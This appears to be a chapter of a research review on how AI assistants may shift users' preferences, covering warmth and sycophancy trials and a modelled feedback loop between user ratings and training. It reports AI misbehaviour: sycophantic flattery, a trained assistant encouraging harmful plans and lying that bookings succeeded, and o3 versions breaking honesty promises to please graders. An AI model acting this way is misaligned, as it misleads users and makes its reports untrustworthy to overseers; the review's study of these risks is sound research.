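Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, enrolled 2,028 UK adults in a four-week trial. Every weekday, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warm ones joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and impersonal.

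The researchers set the warmth with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where −1 subtracts the whole vector and gives the coldest version, 0 is the ordinary model, and +1 adds the whole vector and gives the warmest. They chose this over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can override instructions by asking the model to act like a close friend. The vector also affected flattery, and in tests over a slightly wider range, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5.

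After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or about 3.6. About half of the change therefore came from people tiring of warmth, and the other half from people getting used to a cold assistant and finding it more engaging.

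Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.2 points on average, and this gap didn't change significantly over the month. A company would have reached much the same conclusion about warmth in the first week as in the fourth if it had asked users how helpful the assistant was, but not if it had asked how engaging it was.

This looks like an exposure effect, but it goes in the opposite direction from the earlier example of the user with the business plan, whose taste for flattery grew as she used the assistant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind companies usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. But each participant used only one version and had nothing to compare it with, so ratings might have drifted towards the middle of the scale whichever version people used.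 The gap would then narrow without any change in what people prefer. Asking people to choose between a warm and a cold answer, at the start and again at the end, would help rule this out.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish *liking* something, or enjoying it, from *wanting* it, or being driven to seek more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in their participants. They measured liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and at the end of the study how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

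Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment.

The wish for future companionship was 5.83 points higher among people who had used a warm version than among those who had used a cold one (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers before the trial. This is the difference between the groups at the end of the month, not the rise over the month, and part of it could come from cold versions putting people off. The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or debate UK policy. This mattered at least as much as warmth, with personal conversations raising the wish by 7.5 points compared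 with policy debates.

One conversation doesn't seem to be enough for a model's warmth to change how much people want AI companionship. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 other people had a single conversation with one of the same versions, and warmth made no significant difference a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for companionship all peaked at a strength of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The median model from 2025 scored about +0.28, closer to the peak than to any other strength they tested.

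Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting (here, sadness at the end of the week) had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
|---|---|---|
| Liking went up | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking went down | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23.0% who liked the model less but wanted it more as showing signals of dependency. This figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who used the cold versions, and counts any change in the relevant direction, however small. Liking and wanting moved together for most people, and the pattern was rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both by chance.

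The comparison between versions is better evidence of a split. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, it was about one more for every 11.

### Choosing the same partner again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues studied whether people prefer to confide in an AI or another person. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said which they would rather talk to about it. Regardless of their answer, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or another participant, and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, participants said which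 they would choose next time.

Among people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a person. Shi and colleagues describe such choices as *path-dependent*, meaning that earlier choices or experiences influence later ones.

The comparison might suggest that five minutes with an AI made many people want more of it. But the number of people in each group who had chosen an AI beforehand gives a different picture:

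| | Talked to the AI (529 people) | Talked to a person (415 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI before the conversation | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Chose an AI for next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |
| Change | +2.4 points | −16.7 points |

More than 5 points of the almost 25-point gap existed before anyone had talked to a partner. Most of the rest arose because people who talked to a person became more willing to do so again. Many had expected a stranger to judge them, but on a seven-point scale they found the stranger 1.23 points less judgemental than they had feared. People also rated the AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had predicted, but this hardly changed the overall share who chose it.

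These results are consistent with stable preferences. Participants may have wanted the same thing throughout, such as a sympathetic listener who wouldn't judge them, and changed only their beliefs about who could provide it. Their choices would then shift, and a company that recorded only those choices would see an apparent shift in preference, whether the change in belief was learning or distortion.

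The groups weren't perfectly comparable. The researchers paired people with an AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes, and they later excluded more of the human conversations than of the AI ones because one side had sent too few messages. Participants also made their second choice immediately after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts.

### Higher ratings from people who chose the AI

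The same experiments provide unusually direct evidence of a selection effect. People who had wanted an AI and got one enjoyed the conversation about 1.1 points more on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a person, and they also rated their partner as more empathetic. People who had wanted a person but got the AI generally rated it no higher than others rated their human partners. The exception was satisfaction, where the AI had a smaller advantage that became clear only when Shi and colleagues combined the two experiments.

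The difference may arise because people who chose the AI already had a higher opinion of it, which could have influenced how they experienced similar replies. The replies themselves don't seem to explain it, since a language model's empathy scores for them did not differ between people who had chosen the AI and people who hadn't. People also weren't simply happier because they got what they asked for, since those who talked to a person gave similar ratings whether or not they had wanted to.

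Everyone who rates a commercial assistant has, in some sense, chosen to use it, so their ratings could be higher than the wider public's would be even if the assistant had never changed what anyone wants.

Habits from one assistant may also affect how people see another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How participants saw their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Participants may have learned from their companions what to expect from a chatbot, or people who see a mind in one chatbot may tend to see one in others. Because participants had picked their own companions, the results fit either explanation.

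### A month of ChatGPT, by topic

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial in collaboration with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. One group received personal topics to discuss, another received non-personal topics, and a third could talk about anything. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a person.

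| Topic of conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Using ChatGPT every day doesn't appear to have been enough on its own to make people want to confide in it, since the group with non-personal topics hardly changed. The change in the open group is perhaps the most relevant to ordinary use, because nobody told these people to discuss their feelings. Within the groups, people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often. That is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings.

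Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so no group shows how preferences would have changed without it. The non-personal group is a partial substitute, because news about AI or a change of season would have affected all three groups. A more serious problem is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others dropped out, missed daily tasks or hardly used the chatbot. If people who disliked discussing their feelings with ChatGPT left the personal group, the shift would look larger than it was.

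On the first day, 31.6% of the people analyzed in the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. That gap is larger than random assignment would usually leave between groups of this size. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial choice, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

### What people say they want and what they pick

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery more directly. They first asked 228 people about a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and others did the same for an AI. People considered understanding and reassurance much more important from a friend or relative than from an AI, but practical advice about equally important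 from both.

In a later experiment, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled assistants in random order. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked the other assistants to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

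The first group compared an AI with a friend, whereas the second compared three AIs, so it would be too strong to conclude that people say they don't want emotional support from an AI and then choose it anyway. Someone can consistently think that comfort matters more from her sister and still prefer the most comforting of three chatbots. The two questions also draw attention to different things, much as choosing a bet and pricing it do. Since the conversations were only three turns long, the 54.6% measures how appealing sycophancy is before weeks of use could change what people want.

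The longer trial involved 1,364 people. For three weeks, most of them had four conversations a week with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had none. The conversations covered situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from people close to them. They were still more inclined to ask people, but the difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one.

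This effect is small. It appeared early and then persisted, so it is better evidence that people quickly find a sycophantic assistant attractive than that the attraction keeps growing. The result also can't show whether using an AI at all draws people away from their friends, because the group without an AI took only the first and last surveys, leaving no weekly figures to compare.

People did feel increasingly understood by their assistant over the three weeks, especially if it was sycophantic, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the UK trial, where the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models. The trials used different models and topics, and the UK measure also included feeling connected to the AI. Neither trial can show which of these differences matters.

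The sycophantic assistant may also have affected how people saw their friends and families. Participants who used it were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this satisfaction measure as exploratory. Two of their main measures, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no significant difference.

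### Changes within one conversation

Flattery may begin to affect a user before she gives her first rating. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to spend eight turns talking to an AI about a real conflict in their own lives. The AI either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves about one point further "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

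They also preferred the AI that had this effect on them. Participants rated sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality in this experiment and in two others, in which another 1,605 people read replies about imaginary conflicts. Those in the live conversations were also 13% more willing to use the sycophantic AI again.

This is close to the case Carroll and colleagues describe under final reward, where an answer changes the rater's mind before she scores it. Someone newly convinced that she was right will naturally think highly of the adviser who agreed with her. But people might rate agreement highly even if it didn't change their minds, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also had no neutral version of the AI for comparison, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking criticism of their behaviour rather than liking flattery.

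Cheng and colleagues also told some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all of them. Readers rated the replies lower in quality when they believed an AI had written them, but the endorsement shifted their judgement of the conflict just as much whether they thought the writer was an AI or a person.

### Whether people become dependent

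If several weeks of use created a strong need for an assistant, people might notice it themselves. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week trial that looked for this. Researchers asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters, while 60 others used AI as they normally would.

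Attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, a difference of 33 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 2 to 64, and one of the suggested activities was trying to build a friendship with the AI. Self-reported dependence, such as relying on AI too much or failing to cut down, rose by about 9% in both groups, with a difference of −0.72 points (interval −11.69 to 10.25).

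This result is evidence against a large rise in dependence, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The trial was small and short, and most participants reported little dependence to begin with. It also measured dependence, which is narrower than a change in preference. A user can come to prefer flattering comments on her business plans without feeling that she needs them, so even a precise null result for dependence would not show whether her ratings had changed.

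Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 people a second time after a year. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI in the first survey, such as escape, company or entertainment, were more likely to report problematic use in the second, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with their lives. The link was strongest where people used AI to manage their feelings. The researchers measured problematic use only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had increased. The motives may also reflect differences between people that existed before they first used AI.

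### From choosing a partner to rating an answer

Most of these experiments measured what people intended to do or whom they would choose to talk to. Such answers can change without much change in behaviour. In one test by Kirk and colleagues, participants could leave immediately at the end of the month or give up some of their time to say goodbye to their AI. Overall, 44% stayed, but users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to stay than users of the cold ones, even though they had expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship.

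People also choose a partner for many reasons. Someone may prefer an AI to a stranger because it is available at midnight or won't gossip, and neither reason affects whether she wants it to flatter her. To learn whether using an assistant changes people's ratings, researchers would need them to rate the same answers before and after several weeks of use, and none of these experiments did this. The daily ratings in the UK trial come closest, but participants rated a new conversation each time.

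In the earlier example, months of flattery added 0.8 to the appeal of a flattering answer. These experiments don't estimate that number or establish whether it is positive or negative. The novelty of a warm assistant can wear off, which would make the number negative, but a user's growing sense that the assistant understands her would make it positive. Both could happen to the same user, so a company that assumed her taste for flattery only grows might correct her ratings in the wrong direction.

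## Does training on shifted feedback make the shift larger?

If using an assistant makes people like flattery slightly more, training on their ratings could turn this into a large change. That would take three steps:

1. **Answers change preferences.** People who use a flattering assistant come to like flattery more.
2. **Preferences change ratings.** They give flattering answers more thumbs-up and choose them more often in pairs.
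3. **Ratings change the next model.** The company trains a new model on this feedback, and it flatters more than the old one.

Users of the new model then receive more flattery, and the process repeats. The process may never start, because the appeal of a warm assistant can fade with use. Even if all three steps happen, the shift may shrink from one model to the next.

### A worked example with a threshold

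Suppose that a share m of an assistant's answers are flattering. Once users have got used to the assistant, flattering answers have gained an extra appeal of

s = 1.2m.

On reflection, these users prefer candour by 0.4, like the user with the business plan, so the gap that the company measures is s − 0.4. The company trains every new model from the same starting model, which flatters half the time, and uses a penalty strength β of 1/8. The best possible next model then flatters in a share of its answers equal to

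σ(8(s − 0.4)).

If the current model flatters in 10% of its answers, the shift is 0.12 and the measured gap is −0.28. The next model therefore flatters in σ(−2.24), or 9.6%, of its answers. If the current model flatters in 25%, the next one flatters in 31%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Model | Starting at 10% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 25% |
| Second | 9.6% | 31% |
| Third | 9.3% | 44% |
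| Fourth | 9.1% | 74% |
| Fifth | 8.9% | 98% |
| Eventually | 8.3% | 99.8% |

The threshold is a flattery rate of about 16%. A model that flatters this often gives its users just enough of a taste for flattery that the next model flatters equally often. Below the threshold, flattery declines until it settles near 8%, and above it, flattery climbs to almost 100%. Near 8%, an extra percentage point of flattery in one model adds about 0.7 points to the next, so the increase dies out. Near 16%, it adds about 1.3 points, so the increase grows with every round.

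The company could easily miss the start of the climb in flattery. Users of the model that flatters in 25% of its answers choose the candid answer 52% of the time, and users of its successor choose it slightly more than half the time. Training on their votes still makes each new model flatter less than the starting model does, but each round removes less flattery than the one before.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their real equivalents. If exposure had a weaker effect, there might be no threshold, and flattery would end up rare however common it was at first.

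A similar loop could occur without anyone's taste changing. If people who dislike flattery leave, the remaining users will rate it higher on average, and the next model, trained on those ratings, may drive away more people who prefer candour. The company would see much the same trend in its ratings as if users' tastes had changed.

### Whether raters reward agreement

Annotators favoured answers that agreed with the user before most people had used a chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from paid annotators. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the annotator chose. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors.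 Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

They also collected 266 misconceptions and asked people to choose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly agreed with it. People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

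Anthropic published its comparisons in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so few of the annotators could have spent much time with a flattering assistant. Raters can therefore prefer agreement without a feedback loop, and finding this preference in today's ratings doesn't show that assistants created it.

Newer work suggests that this taste is fairly weak and depends on who is rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three datasets validated the user. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the percentage in which it was less so:

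| Dataset | Who chose | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Paid annotators | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Some of this preference is harmless, since people should like an assistant to agree with them when they are right. But of the three datasets, the Chatbot Arena votes are the closest to ordinary user feedback, and they strongly favour responses that validate moral and personal claims the grader judged invalid. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. The Arena result fits this conjecture, though the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models.

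### Ratings of real Claude conversations

The most direct evidence from a deployed assistant comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to search conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would distort one of three things:

- **The user's picture of reality:** for example, the assistant confirms her suspicion that colleagues are spying on her.
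- **Her value judgements:** she lets the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Her actions:** she hands over a personal decision, or sends her partner messages that the assistant wrote.

In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076%. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

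Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values, but the researchers often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

The pattern held across topics, so generous ratings of personal conversations don't fully explain it. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. In the researchers' summaries, many of the severe cases ran for dozens of exchanges. People who dislike an assistant's answers probably leave sooner, which would raise the ratings of long conversations whatever their content.

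Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated sample over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A feedback loop would produce such a rise, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. They suggest that users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems, or that different people may have started giving ratings. The study didn't follow individual users, so it can't show whether anyone's ratings changed with use.

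### From ratings to the next model

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case in which user ratings may have made an assistant more flattering. The update combined a reward based on users' ratings with better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, even a mild preference for flattery among users could have been enough to shift the assistant's behavior, because the main signal counted for less.

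Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. If users preferred agreement, that preference would therefore have biased the release test in the same direction as the training.

This was at most one pass through the loop. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, too soon to train a successor on ratings from people who had got used to it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalise flattery that people tire of, but it can also reward an assistant for changing what satisfies them.

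Controlled tests show that optimisation can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the question. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score for 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring replies made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

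Ratings may also not be the main source of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning on examples of good answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of 13 model versions, argues that findings about these stages conflict partly because of how sycophancy is measured. The results of a test that counts how often a model gives in to the user also depend on how firmly the model held its first answer.

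These results weaken the case that preference training creates flattery, but they don't rule out the loop. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), how a behaviour spreads in reinforcement learning depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. So flattery that is already present could spread if users' ratings began to favour it. It could also pass from one model to the next without any ratings, because OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on answers written by existing models.

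### Repeated training on simulated users

Williams and Carroll come closest to running the loop, but with language models in the role of users. An assistant based on Llama 3 talked to the simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback. They trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated this with the new version. In one setting, users rewarded encouragement for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. In another, they reacted badly when the assistant admitted that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage the harmful plans and to lie that bookings had succeeded.

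In a variation on the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour only among the 2%. It could also learn to do this from cues other than gullibility. A company that looked only at the assistant's average behaviour could miss the harmful encouragement.

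The simulated users gave feedback by fixed rules, and their tastes didn't change from round to round. The experiments therefore show that repeated training can exploit a weakness that some users already have, but not that it makes the weakness grow. Williams and Carroll also tried rewarding the assistant over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than using one or two steps.

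More recent work suggests that models can learn a general tendency to please whoever grades them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest:

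| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. If users' ratings were the grade, a model like this might follow a change in their taste as soon as it had evidence of it, before training had rewarded each new kind of flattery. This is speculative, because the experiments mostly involved coding tasks and automated graders, and a model may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

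### The least tested step

The step from changed preferences to changed ratings has the least evidence. Neither these studies nor the experiments on exposure had people rate the same answers before and after they got used to an assistant. None of these studies took real users through the whole loop.

A direct test would randomly assign users to a flattering or a candid assistant, then train a new assistant on each group's ratings and give it to that group. Both groups would rate the same fixed set of answers in every round. If training enlarged the shift, the difference between their ratings would grow each round.

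### What could hold the loop back

Companies can weaken the loop by combining user ratings with other rewards. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model for hearts would give too much weight to a positive tone if used alone. In the worked example, if half of the reward came from people who had never used the assistant and who preferred candour by 0.4, the measured gap would fall from 1.2m − 0.4 to 0.6m − 0.4. The threshold would then disappear. Even if the first model always flattered, later models would eventually flatter in about 5% of their answers.

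A test by Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggests that such mixtures can help. They used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The reward model therefore didn't amplify the problem as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it didn't correct it either.

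Replacing users with AI judges won't necessarily correct the shift. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose written criteria either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down.

In the simulations by Williams and Carroll, adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of making the booking.

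Users may also provide a correction themselves. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained after the GPT-4o update that the model had become obsequious. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery, some of whom thought users' demand for validation had helped cause it. If people tire of flattery, the loop runs in reverse. In the worked example, changing the shift from 1.2m to −0.6m would bring flattery down to about 3% from any starting point.

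This correction works only if flattery reaches people who dislike it. Personalisation could prevent that, because an assistant can learn whom to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that flattered only the people who rewarded it would receive few complaints, and its average rating could keep rising.

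## Can shaping be detected in feedback data?

A rising average rating can mean that an assistant's answers have improved or that its users have come to like what it gives them. A company that has only its own feedback can't tell which. Let q_A and q_B be the appeal of two answers to someone who has never used the assistant, and let s be the extra appeal that answers like A have gained through use. In the Bradley-Terry model,

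P(A chosen over B) = σ(q_A − q_B + s).

Suppose developers raise the quality of answer A, q_A, by δ. The probability that a user votes for A over B becomes σ((q_A + δ) − q_B + s). If A stays the same but users' taste for such answers, s, grows by δ, the probability becomes σ(q_A − q_B + (s + δ)), which is the same number. Any record of votes is therefore equally probable under both explanations, so fitting a model to the votes can't distinguish them. Adding a separate term for warmth or flattery doesn't help, because it would measure the taste users arrived with plus the taste they acquired.

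Thumbs-up ratings have the same problem. In the samples of Claude ratings that Sharma, McCain and colleagues collected, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Each month's sample had 42,857 ratings, so chance would rarely produce a fall this large. The fall is 0.12 in log-odds, the scale inside σ. Claude's answers may have become worse by that amount, its users may have become harder to please by that amount, or different users may have rated the answers.

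A company needs extra information to separate these explanations. It can save a set of answers and have people rate them at different times, so that any change in the ratings can't come from changes in the answers. It can also have people with different histories rate the same answers, so that any difference comes from the people.

### Why consistency checks miss a stable shift

The four consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose all compare a person's ratings with her other ratings. If months of flattery have added 0.8 to the appeal of a flattering answer, that 0.8 is present on both days, under both wordings and in both orders, so it cancels out of every comparison. The user with the business plan would pass all four checks and look like an ideal rater.

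Repeating a question after several months could reveal a taste that is still changing, but people also change their ratings for other reasons. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had people revisit answers they had rated earlier, 69% of which were about homework and assignments. Some participants revised a rating because of how the answer turned out when they tried it, and others because they had checked it against other models, websites or people. Someone who lowers a rating after finding an error may still have the same preferences.

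### How a rating comes about

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. The graph for user feedback has these main arrows:

- **Assistant to outputs:** the assistant determines which answers the user receives.
- **Outputs to rating:** she rates better answers higher.
- **Outputs to preference, and preference to rating:** the answers change what she likes, which changes her ratings.
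- **Original taste to assistant, prompts and rating:** what she liked beforehand affects which assistant she picks, what she asks and how she rates.
- **Outputs and taste to staying:** whether she is still there to rate depends on what she received and on what she likes.

The company sees ratings only from users who stay, which creates selection effects. Few of those users give ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for programmers, users rated only about 200 of 36,000 turns.

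Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what developers have to assume before they can read such data causally. They treat a prompt and its two answers like a drug in a medical trial, and the user's choice as the outcome. Each person has a hypothetical choice for every pair she could have seen, but the company observes only her choices on pairs she did see. Three assumptions are enough to estimate the rest:

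- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one she would make when given that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the pairs that people see are unrelated to what they would choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions, the share of people who chose A over B in the data equals the share who would choose A if everyone saw the pair. The same text rarely appears twice, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply positivity to features of the text, such as truthfulness. They must then assume those features capture everything that affects the rating.

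Positivity is nearly violated when two features almost always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated raters who valued following instructions three times as much as truthfulness. They trained reward models on data in which the two features were unrelated or increasingly correlated, then tested them on pairs where the features tended to conflict. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with unrelated features in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the loss. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63.

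Their other experiment concerns unconfoundedness. They give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model could wrongly learn that people in general like jargon. To measure this, they simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often a user's prompts matched what she cared about. When the two always matched, three different reward models got less than 55% of the mismatched cases right, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the match loosened, especially for a model Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had trained to ignore clues about the type of prompt.

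This work covers lasting differences between people that affect both what they ask and how they rate, but not shaping, because its graph has no arrow from the answers back to what the user wants. What each simulated user cares about stays fixed, and the reward model receives it as a label.

A company could try replacing that label with a record of each user's past exposure. But if all its users have spent the past six months with the same assistant, it has no ratings from anyone who hasn't, so positivity fails completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend randomising which prompts and answers people rate. This would accurately measure what the company's users prefer now, with any shift already included. But to measure the shift itself, the company has to randomise what people used beforehand.

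### A randomised test with common answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, propose giving people different AI models to use and then having them all rate the same saved answers. For warmth, such a test could work like this:

1. **Assign people at random.** For two months, one group uses a warm assistant and another uses a plain one that is equally accurate. A third group gets neither. Many of its members will already use some other assistant, so "unexposed" means only that they haven't used the two in the trial.
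2. **Give everyone the same test.** Each person chooses between saved pairs of answers, one warm and one plain, with the same content. The answers have no labels and appear in random order. People who stopped using their assistant take the test too.
3. **Add control pairs.** Some pairs differ only in something else, such as whether a piece of code works. If the groups also disagree about these, the explanation is probably not a taste for warmth.
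4. **Repeat the test after a washout.** Everyone spends a month with the same plain assistant, then judges a second, similar set. A difference that disappears was probably a temporary reaction.

The saved answers keep quality constant, so a difference between the randomly assigned groups should come from what they used. Suppose the results are:

| Group | Chose the warm answer | Difference from unexposed |
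|---|---|---|
| Warm assistant | 64% | +9 points |
| Plain assistant | 52% | −3 points |
| Unexposed | 55% | |

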